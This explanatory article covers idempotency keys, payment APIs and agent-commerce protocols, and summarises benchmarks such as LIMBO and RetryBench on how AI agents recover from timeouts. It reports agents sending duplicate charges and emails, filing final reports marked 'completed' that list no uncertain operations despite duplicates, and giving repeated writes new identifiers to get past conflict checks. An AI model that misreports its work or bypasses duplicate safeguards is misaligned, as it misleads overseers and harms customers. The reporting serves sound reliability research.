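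For version 1 of its API, Stripe recommends retrying an unresolved operation only within the first 24 hours. After that, a developer should check Stripe's records to find out what happened, rather than retry with the old key or a new one, and contact support if the records don't settle it.

### What a key doesn't cover

On some services, an idempotency key doesn't make every call safe to retry. For example, dzbuild never stores the response to a request that creates an access key, because the response contains a secret that dzbuild shows only once. A retry with the same idempotency key therefore runs the call again and can create a second access key.

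Adyen doesn't check keys across regions, so if an agent sends a payment to one regional endpoint, gets a timeout and tries another, the second region doesn't recognise the key. When its store of keys is unavailable, Adyen returns a 503 and marks the error as safe to retry. If this happens often, Adyen suggests either pausing or sending requests without a key. Sending without a key is reasonable for a payment that nobody has attempted yet, but for one that has already timed out, it removes the only protection against a duplicate.

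A key also covers only the operation at the service that receives it. Key 7f3a prevents a second charge for invoice 1042, but the receipt goes through a mail service that never received the key. If the agent crashes after sending the receipt and restarts the whole task, the payment company returns its saved response. The agent mistakes this for a new successful charge and sends the customer a second receipt.

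Duplicates can also arise behind the service that receives the key. If an online shop accepts an order with a key and then asks a payment company to charge the card, the agent's key doesn't automatically reach the payment company. The shop has to send its own key with the charge request and reuse it whenever its systems retry, or the payment company can charge the customer twice for one order.

Some protection against duplicates doesn't depend on keys. By default, Adyen won't let the refunds on a payment add up to more than the captured amount. A repeated full refund therefore fails even if the agent used a new key, but a repeated partial refund could still go through if the total stays within that amount.

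### The draft standard

The header still has no finished standard. The IETF's working group announced the first draft in *I-D Action* (2021) on July 1 of that year. Drafts expire after six months at most, and version 07 expired on April 18, 2026. The group published version 08 on October 22, and it expires on April 25, 2027. It is still a working-group document, not an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its standards.

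Version 08 of the draft makes keys a little more uniform, but leaves the most important choices to each service. A server must document its rules for keys, including any expiry, but the draft sets no minimum lifetime and makes fingerprints optional. Under the current text, a server answers a repeat of a completed request with a response consistent with the user's intent having been carried out, though the draft lists that wording as open for discussion. Version 2 of Stripe's API seems closer to this rule than version 1, which may replay a 500 for a charge that went through.

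According to the draft, a client also can't assume a server will honour a key unless it knows the server supports it. Providers differ in how they accept the key. Stripe and Adyen use a header called `Idempotency-Key`, PayPal uses `PayPal-Request-Id`, Chargebee uses `chargebee-idempotency-key`, and Square requires the key in the request body. An agent that sends Stripe's header to PayPal may get a normal response but no protection against duplicates.

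### Keys in protocols for agent purchases

Newer protocols for agent purchases make idempotency keys part of the basic exchange. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* introduces ACP, an open standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created. In ACP, the agent opens a checkout session with a shop, updates it as the buyer makes choices, and completes it with a payment.

Idempotency keys were optional in the December 11, 2025 version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, according to its *Checkout* reference. The April 17, 2026 version requires a key for requests that change a checkout, a cart or a delegated payment, except at some endpoints, according to the *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a software kit from the payment company SumUp. It has separate error codes for a missing key, a key reused with different parameters, and a first request that is still running.

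Adyen still documents its ACP payment endpoint for the older version of September 29, 2025, and doesn't mark the idempotency key as required.

In OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, ChatGPT sends a key with every call to a shop, and the shop must enforce idempotency. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* asks shops to test this before launch by repeating the calls that create and complete a checkout with the same key and confirming that the result is the same. A repeat with different parameters must return a 409. These checks test replay and parameter comparison, but repeating calls one after another wouldn't reveal a missing lock, so a shop should also send two calls with the same key at the same moment.

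ACP may still lack a common lifetime for keys. xpay's *ACP*, a vendor's page, lists an open request for guidance on the subject.

The April 8, 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires a server that receives an idempotency key to store it with the result for at least 24 hours, return that result for repeated requests, and answer with a 409 error if the parameters have changed. It is less clear whether every shop must support keys. The table of headers marks the key as required, but the text below it says only that operations that change something "SHOULD support idempotency", and the cancellation example has no key.

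Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, which covers its implementation of a later UCP version, requires an agent to send a unique key with the riskiest calls, those that complete or cancel a checkout. Its examples of creating and updating a checkout have no key, but this does less harm because neither call takes a payment. Shopify has also announced mandatory keys for inventory and refund operations from version 2026-04 of its API.

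UCP's draft text describes a case where a new key is correct. If a shop refuses to complete a checkout because the buyer still has to take some step, UCP treats the next attempt after that step as a new operation. This differs from the 500 error because the shop has confirmed that it did not accept the first attempt.

A protocol can require an agent to send a key, which prevents the first mistake behind Li's leftover duplicates, a missing key. It can't prevent the second, a changed key, because it can't detect that two different keys belong to the same purchase. ACP's sessions provide some further protection. In the December 2025 reference, a shop returns a 409 if an agent tries to complete a session that is already complete, so retrying with a new key in the same session doesn't buy the basket twice. An agent that responds to a timeout by opening a new session avoids this check, and the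 shop receives two separate orders.

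## What do agents do after a call times out?

Keys and careful checks prevent duplicates only if agents use them. Researchers have mostly used simulated services to study whether they do, because there they can make a call time out, choose whether it takes effect without telling the agent, and count the effects afterwards. Several examples above and most of the figures in this section come from LIMBO, Li's set of simulated services.

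### How LIMBO tests an agent

Each LIMBO episode gives an agent one office task. According to the prompt, the agent works at a fictional company, ACME Corp, its tools act on live systems, and the user can't answer questions. The tools belong to six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li wrote twelve task templates, such as billing two or three customers for an invoice and notifying the finance team. The longest needs about ten writes across five services. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once.

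The agent can wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or ask an on-call operator. The operator looks up what actually happened to every write that returned an error and replies after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent files a report that marks the task as completed, partial or failed and lists any operation whose outcome it is unsure about.

In each test of recovery, Li's software interferes with one chosen write. It has twelve faults available:

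- Four timeouts. The service never carries out the request, carries it out but loses the reply, carries it out after 90 seconds, or carries it out after a delay of between 40 seconds and 2 hours.
- Two 500 errors, one for a request that failed and one for a request that took effect.
- A batch of database rows that times out half done.
- A redelivery, where the service carries out one request twice and returns an ordinary success.
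- Four failures that are what they seem: a 503, a 429, a lasting outage, and a renamed field that makes the service reject the request.

Every model is given the same tasks, with the same faults in the same places. The grader checks each episode against a ledger of every effect the services produced, so it doesn't rely on the agent's report of what it did or on another model's assessment.

Li ran 25,930 episodes. The main experiment used 7,484 of them to test nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft on every fault except the timeout with the variable delay. The other episodes varied the prompt, the services or the software around the model.

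### Duplicates by fault

Li counts six of the nine models as frontier: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker models in the table are GPT-5.4-mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
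| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight and took effect later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| It took effect twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, did far worse. It duplicated the write in 83% of episodes where the write had taken effect even though the call returned an error or timed out, and in 84% of late commits. It finished only 87% of its planned episodes because of a usage quota, so Li leaves it out of the pooled figures.

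The 0.5% duplicate rate is a good result. After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the request had taken effect before doing anything else, which works when only the reply was lost. Agents still retried when the request had never taken effect, completing the task 99% of the time and making duplicates in only 0.6% of episodes.

The 500 error caused more trouble than the timeout, although the write had taken effect in both cases. The weaker models often treated the 500 as proof that the write had failed.

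The checking that works for lost replies fails for late commits, as the Opus 5.5 trace showed earlier. In 297 late-commit episodes the agent sent the write again within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these ended in a duplicate. Another 123 agents waited at least a minute before sending again, and all of them made a duplicate. This doesn't show that waiting is harmful, because nearly all of the agents that waited were using services whose reads lag, and they made the mistake described earlier of counting the lag from the moment of the error. The quick retries probably led to duplicates less often because some of those writes were safe to repeat. When the agent never sent the write again, only 1% of 84 episodes ended in a duplicate.

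The frontier models differed most on late commits, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one trace, Astra had the same LinkedIn announcement that Opus 5.5 published twice. Like Opus 5.5, it got a timeout and found no post, but it escalated instead of publishing again, and the announcement appeared once. The estimates are imprecise because there were only twelve task templates, but Li's 95% interval for Astra (13% to 42%) is entirely below the interval for Opus 5.5 (51% to 82%).

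The redelivery figure barely depends on the model. All eight models in the pooled results scored 74% or 75%, because the agent sees a normal success and has nothing to react to. The figure depends on whether each write was idempotent or already carried a key, so 74% is roughly the share of LIMBO's tested writes that had neither protection. A benchmark with more billing tasks and fewer emails would have produced a lower number.

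Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in duplicates that the statistical model explained. For faults that an immediate read-back can settle, the choice of AI model accounted for 53% and the tool contract (the idempotency keys and reads the service offers) for 30%. For late commits and redeliveries, the contract accounted for 81% and the choice of AI model for 8%.

Li's preregistration, the plan of hypotheses and analyses recorded before the main experiment, did not include this split. The planned analysis pooled all these faults and attributed 56% to the fault, 36% to the contract and 9% to the model. The later split is exploratory but easier to interpret. Even without any modelling, the duplicate rates in the table show the same pattern, in which a better model helps a lot when there is evidence to find.

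### A misleading read-back was worse than none

One would expect an agent to do worst where it can't check at all. In LIMBO the frontier models did better there than where they could check. These are their duplicate rates when the write had taken effect or was about to, leaving redeliveries aside:

| Kind of write | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| Idempotent | 0.0% |
| Accepts an idempotency key | 1.5% |
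| No key, and no way to read back | 13% |
| No key, with reads that are always up to date | 28% |
| No key, with reads that lag | 31% |

The agents' behaviour explains the order. They escalated to the operator in 87% of episodes when they had no read path. When they had one, they checked for themselves 96% of the time if the reads were up to date and 89% if the reads lagged, and they accepted an empty result as correct.

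Late commits account for most of the 28%, because even an up-to-date read misses a write that hasn't committed yet. To isolate the effect of lagging reads, Li looked only at lost replies where the agent had read back before sending the write again. On services with up-to-date reads, 0.8% of those episodes ended in a duplicate, compared with 13.4% on services with lagging reads, even though LIMBO's tool descriptions state each lag. Those statements do help, since the overall duplicate rate on the affected episodes rose from 22% to 34% when Li removed them in a separate test.

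The 13% does not justify hiding services' records. It comes from one kind of write, a post on the simulated X, in a single task template, while the other rows cover emails, tickets, deployments and more. It also depends on an unusually good operator, who is always truthful and knows the outcome of every failed write. The operator takes 15 minutes to answer, by which time any request delayed by 90 seconds has gone through. A colleague who checked X 30 seconds after such a request would have seen no post and given the wrong answer.

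Li ran a version in which the operator never replies. Duplicates barely changed (26%, compared with 28% when the operator replied), so agents didn't generally respond to silence by trying again. But the announcement can go unpublished if nobody answers the agent's question.

### Irreversible writes and false reports

Li found no sign that agents were more careful about repeating irreversible writes, meaning emails and ticket comments, than reversible ones. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write without checking in 9.6% of episodes and a reversible write in 6.3%.

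Agents should be more careful with irreversible writes, but they repeated them without checking slightly more often than reversible ones. The difference is uncertain, with a 90% interval that runs from 1.6 points fewer unchecked repeats for irreversible writes to 8.5 points more. Li's planned test of whether the two rates were within 5 points of each other was inconclusive. The agents may be equally careful with both kinds of write or somewhat less careful with email. They could read in the description of LIMBO's mail tool that a sent message can't be recalled, so they had the information they needed to be more careful.

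The agents' final reports are a bigger worry. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a manager who read only the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Most of these agents weren't hiding anything they knew. Judging by Li's rates, about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redeliveries. After a redelivery, the agent has seen only success, so "completed" is the only report its evidence supports. With a late commit, however, the agent saw a timeout and sent the request twice. It could have added one line listing the operation as uncertain, so a human would know where to look.

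### What happens without the words "exactly once"?

Li reran part of the experiment without the instruction to bill the customer exactly once, because few people will include it when they ask an agent to bill someone. The rerun used six models and otherwise identical episodes.

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A read-back can settle it | 12% | 22% |
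| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

For faults that a read-back can settle, most of the increase came from the weaker models. Without the sentence asking for care, their duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The 0.5% for lost replies is therefore partly a result of asking for care, and would probably be higher with ordinary instructions. Li added this test after preregistration, but it compares the same episodes with and without the sentence, and the first two differences are far too large to be chance.

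Longer advice helped little. In another test, Li added five sentences to the prompt explaining that a timeout doesn't mean failure, that agents should check before repeating an action, and that they should reuse idempotency keys. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash went from duplicates in 40% of episodes to 32%. Opus 5.5 stayed at 23%, and GPT-6 Sol went from 20% to 22%. These models already checked before retrying, and advice to check doesn't help when the first request is still in flight. A prompt that asked the agent to reflect after every error helped none of the four models in the test, and three of them duplicated slightly more often.

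Adding a warning to each tool that it was not idempotent also did not reduce duplicates (22% without the warning, 24% with it). The agents apparently knew that repeating a call could send a duplicate email, but they were wrong about whether the first email had been sent.

### Agents use keys when services offer them

In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key: creating a charge and posting on one social platform. Without being asked, frontier models attached a key to these two kinds of write in 98% of episodes, and the weaker models did so in 85%.

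When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, as the previous section mentioned. The drop was largest for the faults that no amount of checking had solved:

| Fault | Keys on a few writes | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading 500 | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
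| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

These figures pool four models, one of them the weak MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which is why the lost-reply rate starts at 9% and not near zero.

Li then looked at what agents did with their keys when they retried a late commit:

| Keys on the two attempts | Retries | Ended in a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same key on both | 432 | 0% |
| No key on the first attempt | 56 | 68% |
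| A new key on the retry | 2 | 100% |

The result for reused keys matches the prediction from Li's proof. Agents forgot the key at the start far more often than they changed it. In the rare cases where an agent changed its key, it made edits such as adding "-retry1" to the end.

LIMBO's idempotency keys are easier for agents to use than some real ones. Repeating a key in LIMBO returns the original charge, whereas version 1 of Stripe's API can keep returning a saved 500 error for a charge that went through. An agent that keeps getting this error has a much stronger reason to try a new key, and these counts don't measure how often it would avoid doing so.

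In other studies, agents reused their keys much less reliably. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a pilot in AppWorld, a simulated world of shopping, mail and payment apps where agents act by writing Python code. The researchers asked a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to label each write with an identifier, and their software suppressed any write whose identifier it had already seen. This had no detectable effect on harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its code. In one version of the test, the software reported three conflicts on work that was already complete, and the model got around all three with new identifiers. Trofimov and Novikov also cite Rubicon, a study of agents recovering from crashes, where agents generated a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

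The pilot had only 17 episodes and one prompt, so it can't establish how common this is. The difference in tasks may explain why keys changed in 29 of 66 recoveries in the pilot but only 2 of 490 retries in LIMBO. In LIMBO, the agent repeats a single tool call while the original call and its key are still in the conversation. An agent that rewrites a whole block of code, or restarts after a crash, has to recognise that a new line of code is the same operation as an old one and then find its key. LIMBO's low count may apply only to short tasks where the agent can still see its first attempt.

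### A misleading label can make a model drop its key

In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model keeps using the right idempotency key when it can also see a wrong one. An agent could face this in practice if, for example, it had read a log containing another request's key.

The study uses the four simulated software tasks described earlier, in which a call has timed out and a lookup has found nothing. The prompt includes the original key and a full explanation of what the lookup and the keys guarantee, so the model has everything it needs to choose the safe action, which is to retry with the original key.

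Some of the prompts had one extra line that displayed a second, useless key. Liu and colleagues varied only the description of that key, and collected 480 decisions from three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra retried with the original key every time. GPT-5.6 Luna did not:

| Description of the useless key | Retried with the original key | Retried without protection | Left the outcome unresolved |
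|---|---|---|---|
| No second key shown | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

A second round tested three new phrasings of each kind in 480 more decisions, all by Luna. Luna used the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the decoy something like "Possible recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when the prompt used a phrase like "Another key string". Across both rounds, Luna made 48 unprotected retries, all using the decoy.

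The most likely explanation is that "recovery key" sounds like a key for recovering from this situation. The rest of the prompt rules out that reading, but a hurried person could make the same mistake. The effect of the "unrelated" wording is harder to explain. It never led Luna to use the wrong key, but it often stopped Luna from retrying, so the task stayed undone. Even small differences in the disclaimer mattered. Luna recovered safely 39 times out of 40 with "not suggested for use", but only 25 times with "not an endorsement".

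Liu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and capped each answer at 256 tokens, and Luna might well do better with reasoning on and a higher limit. They also chose the phrases themselves. The study shows that a label can override a correct rule in one model under these settings, so developers have reason to be careful about what else they put next to the key in a prompt. It doesn't give a failure rate for agents in general.

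Their other study varied the order in which the prompt listed the four possible actions (retry, stop, wait and unresolved). It tested GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 on the same four tasks with all 24 orders, for a total of 768 decisions. This time the prompts offered no key and barely described the lookup. Half described its evidence as "weak", and the rest didn't describe the evidence at all.

Both models retried less often when "retry" came first in the list. Terra retried about 80% of the time with retry first and 98% otherwise, while GPT-5.4 retried 57% of the time with retry first and 82% otherwise. The effect came mostly from two tasks, starting an automated build and posting a review comment. Liu and colleagues do not say which behaviour is better, because the prompt leaves out the information a model would need to judge the risk. They chose their main significance test after seeing the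 results.

The overall retry rate seems more important than the order effect. Terra retried in 93% of all these decisions, without an idempotency key or proof that the first call had failed. It had made the safe choice every time when the contract was stated explicitly and a key was available.

An agent's decision at one step also doesn't reliably predict its behavior over a whole task. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved all 128 times. In LIMBO, where a model of the same name could keep checking and acting for up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but an agent that holds back at one step has many later chances to resend the request.

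### Other tests of ambiguous failures

LIMBO took its idea of paired worlds, identical except for whether the timed-out call took effect, from Sun's earlier *Did It Happen?* (2026). According to Li, Sun tested five models on 81 templates for software tasks and found that they retried blindly about half the time when they had neither a way to query the call's status nor a stable key. The frontier models in LIMBO did much better on the same kind of fault. Sun's study did not cover lagging reads or half-finished work.

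IdempotencyBench, by Gopnal Swamy, also keeps a hidden record of effects, but the results Li cites come from scripted agents, which are programs that follow fixed rules. These results show how a given retry rule affects a service, but not which rule a language model would follow. The main finding is that a key prevents duplicates only if it stays the same across retries, which matches Li's counts with real models.

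*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recover when the reply to a successful write is lost, meaning they finish the task with nothing duplicated and nothing left out. Each task was run twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with the reply removed, to distinguish agents that can't recover from agents that can't do the task at all. In the main study of 2,880 such pairs, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the reply was removed, they recovered in 46.7% of the tasks they could complete normally.

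In UndoBench, simple retrying produced duplicates in 53% of trials. This figure is not comparable with LIMBO's 0.5% because it measures a retry rule. In that arm of the study, software repeated the failed call up to three times regardless of what the model would have done. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, similarly instructed their baseline agent to retry without checking. The 53% also depends on the choice of tasks, as LIMBO's redelivery figure does. Five of UndoBench's twelve test tasks had no protection against repeats, and the duplicate rate on those was 100%.

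Larger models did not help with simple retrying, which duplicated effects in 66% of trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2. When the call failed before changing anything, the two models recovered 78% of the tasks they could do and made no duplicates in them, but they recovered only 21% when it failed after taking effect.

Sah and colleagues then added server-side keys to all twelve tasks and had the software attach them. Recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool. This agrees with LIMBO on what keys can do, though the two used different simulated services. But keys didn't help when a single call broke off partway through a change with several parts. Four tasks allowed this test, and neither simple retrying nor keys on individual calls recovered any of them.

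*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, by Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), supports LIMBO's finding that weaker models struggle most. They added hazards to AppWorld tasks, including a write that returned the same 500 error whether or not it had taken effect. With this hazard alone, the weaker of their 16 models failed 34% of the tasks they had previously passed, more than with any other hazard. The stronger models failed most often because of messages from other people who tried to change the task. The 34% isn't a duplicate rate, because an agent can also fail a task by not repeating a write that hadn't taken effect.

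### Failures that nobody planted

All these studies inject faults, so they can't show how often agents run into them. The recorded AppWorld runs that Trofimov and Novikov examined come closer to ordinary use. AppWorld's services are simulated too, but the failures in these runs came from errors in the agents' own code. A block of code might add a product to a cart, create an address and then crash while placing the order. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again from the start.

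In 13,988 runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 blocks that failed after at least one write. In 71% of these cases, the agent issued those writes again. A repeated write isn't always a mistake, because the task may call for it, so they sampled 200 episodes and compared the databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. In 143 episodes, they could confirm that the failed block had changed something and judge the result. The recovery did harm in 30 of these. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimated the rate of harm at 24.6%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

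In these cases, the agent had received every reply and could have checked the cart, which already held the product. It therefore didn't face the uncertainty that makes a late commit hard.

The estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 16% to 34%, and mostly describes older models and a single application. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o account for nearly half of the harmful cases, one small model accounts for most of the newer episodes, and 136 of the 145 confirmed partial failures involved the shopping app. Still, agents rarely repaired the damage they caused. Across the whole sample, it remained at the end of the run in 49 of the 51 recoveries that included a harmful action.

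## Which part of an agent system should retry, and which should hold the key?

LIMBO's remaining duplicates showed that models sometimes leave the key off the first attempt or change it later, so it makes sense to let ordinary software handle the key. But several layers of software sit between the model and the payment company, and each may retry on its own.

| Layer | When it may retry | What it has to go on |
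|---|---|---|
| Client library, the vendor's code for calling its API | After a timeout or certain error codes | One request and its response |
| Harness | When a tool call fails | The conversation and all earlier tool calls |
| Workflow engine, which runs a task as a series of saved steps | When a step fails or the process crashes | The saved results of earlier steps |
| Model | When the harness passes on an error | The user's instruction and the text of the conversation |

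### How one charge becomes 18 requests

Suppose every attempt to charge the customer for invoice 1042 times out. The client library tries three times before it returns an error to the harness. The harness calls the library three times before it passes the error to the model, and the model calls the tool twice. The payment company can receive 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests, although the conversation shows only two tool calls. If a workflow engine runs the whole step again, the total rises to 36.

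These are not extreme settings. Stripe's own example configures its library to make up to two retries, which is three attempts.

The number of charges depends on the keys. If no request has a key, and all 18 take effect but the replies get lost, the customer pays $882. Stripe's libraries can generate a key and reuse it for their own retries, so each group of three requests makes at most one charge. But the library generates a new key each time the harness calls it, so six calls can still make six charges, or $294. If software retries across separate library calls or restarts, Stripe therefore tells its developers to generate a key themselves, save it and send it with every attempt. With one key on all 18 requests, the customer pays $49.

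Li measured the effect of hidden retries when most writes have no key. Software between the model and the services repeated any call that returned a timeout, a 429 or a server error, up to three times, without telling the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, and the range across the four models went from 59–79% to 48–51%. A strong model's habit of checking before it retries can't prevent a duplicate that the software makes before the model receives any response.

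The agents seemed to improve by the usual measures. They still completed almost every task, averaging 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7 and taking less than half the simulated time. A developer who tracked only those measures would probably have kept the hidden retries.

Retrying only after a 429 or a 503 did no harm, because in LIMBO both mean that the service did nothing. This suggests that lower layers can retry by themselves if the request has a key or the error proves that nothing happened. Otherwise they should pass the error up, because only a higher layer can check the records or ask someone.

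### Four ways to make a key

If the harness supplies the key, it needs a way to give every attempt at one action the same key and every new action a different one. The table compares four methods in three awkward cases. In the first and last columns, the original charge went through but the reply got lost.

| How the harness makes the key | The model rewords the request | Two identical charges are both intended | The process restarts and tries again |
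|---|---|---|---|
| Random at each attempt | Second charge | Both go through | Second charge |
| Hash of the arguments | Second charge | Only one goes through | No second charge, if the new request is identical |
| Hash of the arguments and a time bucket | Second charge | Both go through only if they fall in different buckets | No second charge, if the request is identical and the bucket is the same |
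| Identifier of the intended action, saved before the first attempt | No second charge | Both go through, with an identifier each | No second charge |

Generating a new random key for each attempt is no better than using no key. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested a model that creates the identifier and then loses its memory of it. They used Anthropic's Claude Code harness with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detects repeats by their reference number. When they restored the agent to a point just before a completed transfer, the model generated a new reference and the bank transferred the money again. The duplicate transfer happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

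A hash is a short value that software computes from data, and the same data always gives the same hash. A key made by hashing needs no storage, since the harness can recompute it after a restart. However, changing "Invoice 1042" to "Payment for invoice 1042" gives a different hash. Two customers' orders for the same $5 coffee on one company account might also give the same hash.

A time bucket is meant to help with the second problem. The harness divides time into intervals of, for example, five minutes and includes the current interval in the hash, so the same request gets a new key later. But a retry can also fall into the next interval and get a new key. If the bucket lasts *B* seconds and the retry comes *d* seconds after the original, with *d* less than *B*, the chance of this is *d*/*B* when requests start at random times. With a five-minute bucket, a retry after 45 seconds would get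 a new key 15% of the time. A day-long bucket cuts this to about 0.05%, but it also blocks most identical charges that the business intends to make on the same day.

### AWS's advice to hash the inputs

AWS's agent guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends making the key by hashing the workflow's ID, the type of task and the request body. It advises against using timestamps or random identifiers generated at retry time, because they would give the retry a different key.

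This works for an ordinary program, which builds the same request from the same data each time. For an agent, it fails in the first case, because the request body includes any wording the model has changed. It keeps two identical charges separate if they belong to different workflows, but merges them if they belong to the same one. After a restart, it works only if the workflow keeps its ID and the model produces exactly the same request.

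AWS's objection to random identifiers is also about when the software generates them. A random identifier is safe if the software saves it before the first attempt, because the retry then reads the same identifier from storage.

Malcolm Featonby's Amazon article *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021) gives a good reason not to identify duplicate requests by their contents alone. A customer who sends two identical requests to start a server may want two servers. Amazon therefore prefers that the caller supply an identifier, which shows whether a request is a retry or a new one.

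One compromise is to hash only some of the fields. A library from AWS lets developers choose which ones. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a framework where each tool lists the fields that go into its key, and a repeated call within 24 hours returns the saved result. If the key for a charge depends on the customer, the invoice number and the amount, the model can reword the description without changing the key. But two intended payments of the same amount towards one invoice would share a key.

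Trofimov and Novikov estimated how well keys made from a call's contents would have worked in the AppWorld runs described earlier. In the 30 harmful recoveries, they checked whether each harmful write matched an earlier successful call. Between 100 and 118 of the 132 harmful writes did, depending on how many fields they compared. The keys would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. In one task that most versions of the key missed, the agent saved the same address 13 times under new names.

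The same keys would also have matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required, across 30 episodes. For example, after an agent emptied a cart, it had to add the same product again. All of these writes were calls to the shopping cart, so a billing service would probably have fewer such collisions. However, the estimate of what the keys would catch is an upper bound, because it assumes that an agent wouldn't change its request after a refusal.

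Forcing the model to use keys did not help either. In the pilot described earlier, 503 of 823 write requests bypassed the software that checked identifiers. Trofimov and Novikov then blocked every such write, but the model still gave repeated writes new identifiers. Harmful recoveries went from 5 to 7 out of 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What to save before the first attempt

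The saved identifier is the only method in the table that handles all three cases, but it needs more than a stored key. For invoice 1042, a careful harness would do the following:

1. It receives the model's tool call and establishes that this is a new action.
2. It writes a record to disk with a new key, the complete request body, the account, the time and the status "pending".
3. It sends the request.
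4. When a reply arrives, it saves the reply and changes the status.
5. After a timeout or a restart, it finds the pending record and sends the same body with the same key.

If the process crashes between steps 2 and 3, the payment company has received nothing and the resend makes the only charge. If it crashes after step 3, the company recognises the key.

The harness has to save the request body because a restarted model may not write the same request again, and Stripe would reject the old key if the description had changed. A service that doesn't compare the contents could cause an error that is harder to notice. If the new request is for $59, the service may return the saved success response for the original $49 request, and the agent would record the wrong amount.

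The harness needs a record of when it made the first attempt, because keys expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the key must outlast the longest possible delay between two attempts, and that the IETF draft gives clients no way to check this. Workflow engines make long delays more likely. A task that pauses on Friday evening for a manager's approval and resumes on Monday morning waits more than 60 hours, but version 1 of Stripe's API guarantees keys for only 24 hours.

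After a timeout, the model may issue a new tool call for the same invoice. The harness must first determine whether this is a retry or another charge, which is probably the hardest step. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry, but this works only if the harness can tell that both calls are for the same action.

A narrower tool makes the match much easier. If the model can only call a tool such as "charge invoice 1042", the software can use the invoice number to find the saved key. It can also take the customer, amount and description from the invoice, so the model has nothing to reword. Payments in instalments would need a number for each instalment, which the business's records should supply.

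### Do wrappers that check before retrying help?

Many services don't accept idempotency keys, so researchers have also tested wrappers, which are software that intercepts tool calls and checks the service's records before allowing a retry.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe a wrapper that sends each request with a key. The key is made from a hash of the agent's ID, the type of action, the contents and a time bucket. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waits, then runs a check written for that action. If the effect is there, the wrapper reports success. If the effect is missing, it resends the request with the same key. If the result is unknown, it doesn't resend. The experiments allowed at most one retry per operation.

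The check covers the whole intended result. For an invoice, that includes the amount as well as the row's existence, because a partly completed write can leave a row with a wrong or missing amount.

The researchers tested the wrapper with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated environment. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times per method at three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. At the highest level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out after dispatch.

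| Task | Fault level | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

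The large drop in duplicates is relative to a baseline agent whose instructions were to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore shows that checking is better than not checking, but gives little evidence of how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks.

In a separate run on the customer task, the researchers compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries had about 80% success and 20% duplicates, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the retries helped.

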